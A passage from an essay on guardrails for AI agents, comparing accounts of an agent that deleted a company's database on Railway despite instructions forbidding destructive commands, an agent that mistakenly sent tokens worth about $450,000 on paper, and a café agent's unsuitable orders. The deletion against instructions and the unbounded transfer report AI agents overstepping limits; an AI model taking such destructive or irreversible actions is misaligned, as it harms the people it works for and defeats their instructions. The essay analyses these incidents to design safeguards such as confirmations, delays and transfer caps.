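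Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same command directly to its servers. It has since added the 48-hour delay to those commands too.

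The deletion still goes ahead after the delay unless somebody reverses it, so the delay is not a hard stop. In the cost model, the delay lowers L by making the action reversible, and it barely inconveniences the customer when the deletion is correct. It works only if the agent has no command for skipping the wait and somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but staff who open an archive once a month could easily miss the 48-hour window.

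Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted to one environment, such as the test system. Crane writes that they could not. Abdelwahab writes that they could, but that this customer had a token with the widest access because Railway's website did not make the choice clear. Railway has more direct knowledge of its software, but also more reason to describe the problem as a confusing menu rather than a missing feature.

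The two accounts also describe different stages of the recovery. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer bookings from payment records and emails. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data, and it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane's post therefore overstates the final loss. Railway's post does not mention the Saturday when rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

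### A transfer with no maximum

A cryptocurrency payment is much harder to reverse than a database deletion, which a hosting company may be able to undo. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a developer known as pashpashpash describes giving an agent a wallet with $50,000 in 2026 and letting it trade and post online. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people asked for money, the agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to them.

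The trouble began when a hard stop at the language model's provider rejected a request because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so every later request failed too. The agent software was designed to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash did not trigger that step. The owner had to start a new session, which had no record of where the 52 million tokens came from.

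In the new session, the agent bought about $300 of tokens to give to a stranger. It then checked the wallet, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. The tokens were worth about $450,000 on paper, 1,500 times the intended gift. No limit on transfer size existed between the agent and the wallet, and there was no fallback once the tokens had been sent.

A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the payment, as would a check that compared the number of tokens bought with the number sent, similar to the one Knight Capital lacked. The owner might have thought of the $50,000 in the wallet as an exposure limit, but strangers could add to the balance without the owner's permission.

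The true loss is uncertain. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold the tokens for around $40,000, less than a tenth of their paper value. Trading in the token earned fees for the agent's wallet, and the story attracted more trading. The owner therefore had a financial interest in publicity, which is a reason to treat the account of the incident with some care.

A maximum quantity would not catch orders for unsuitable items. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs, a company whose AI agent runs a café. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Many cafés could use those quantities, so a gate would have to compare each order with the menu and the kitchen's equipment.
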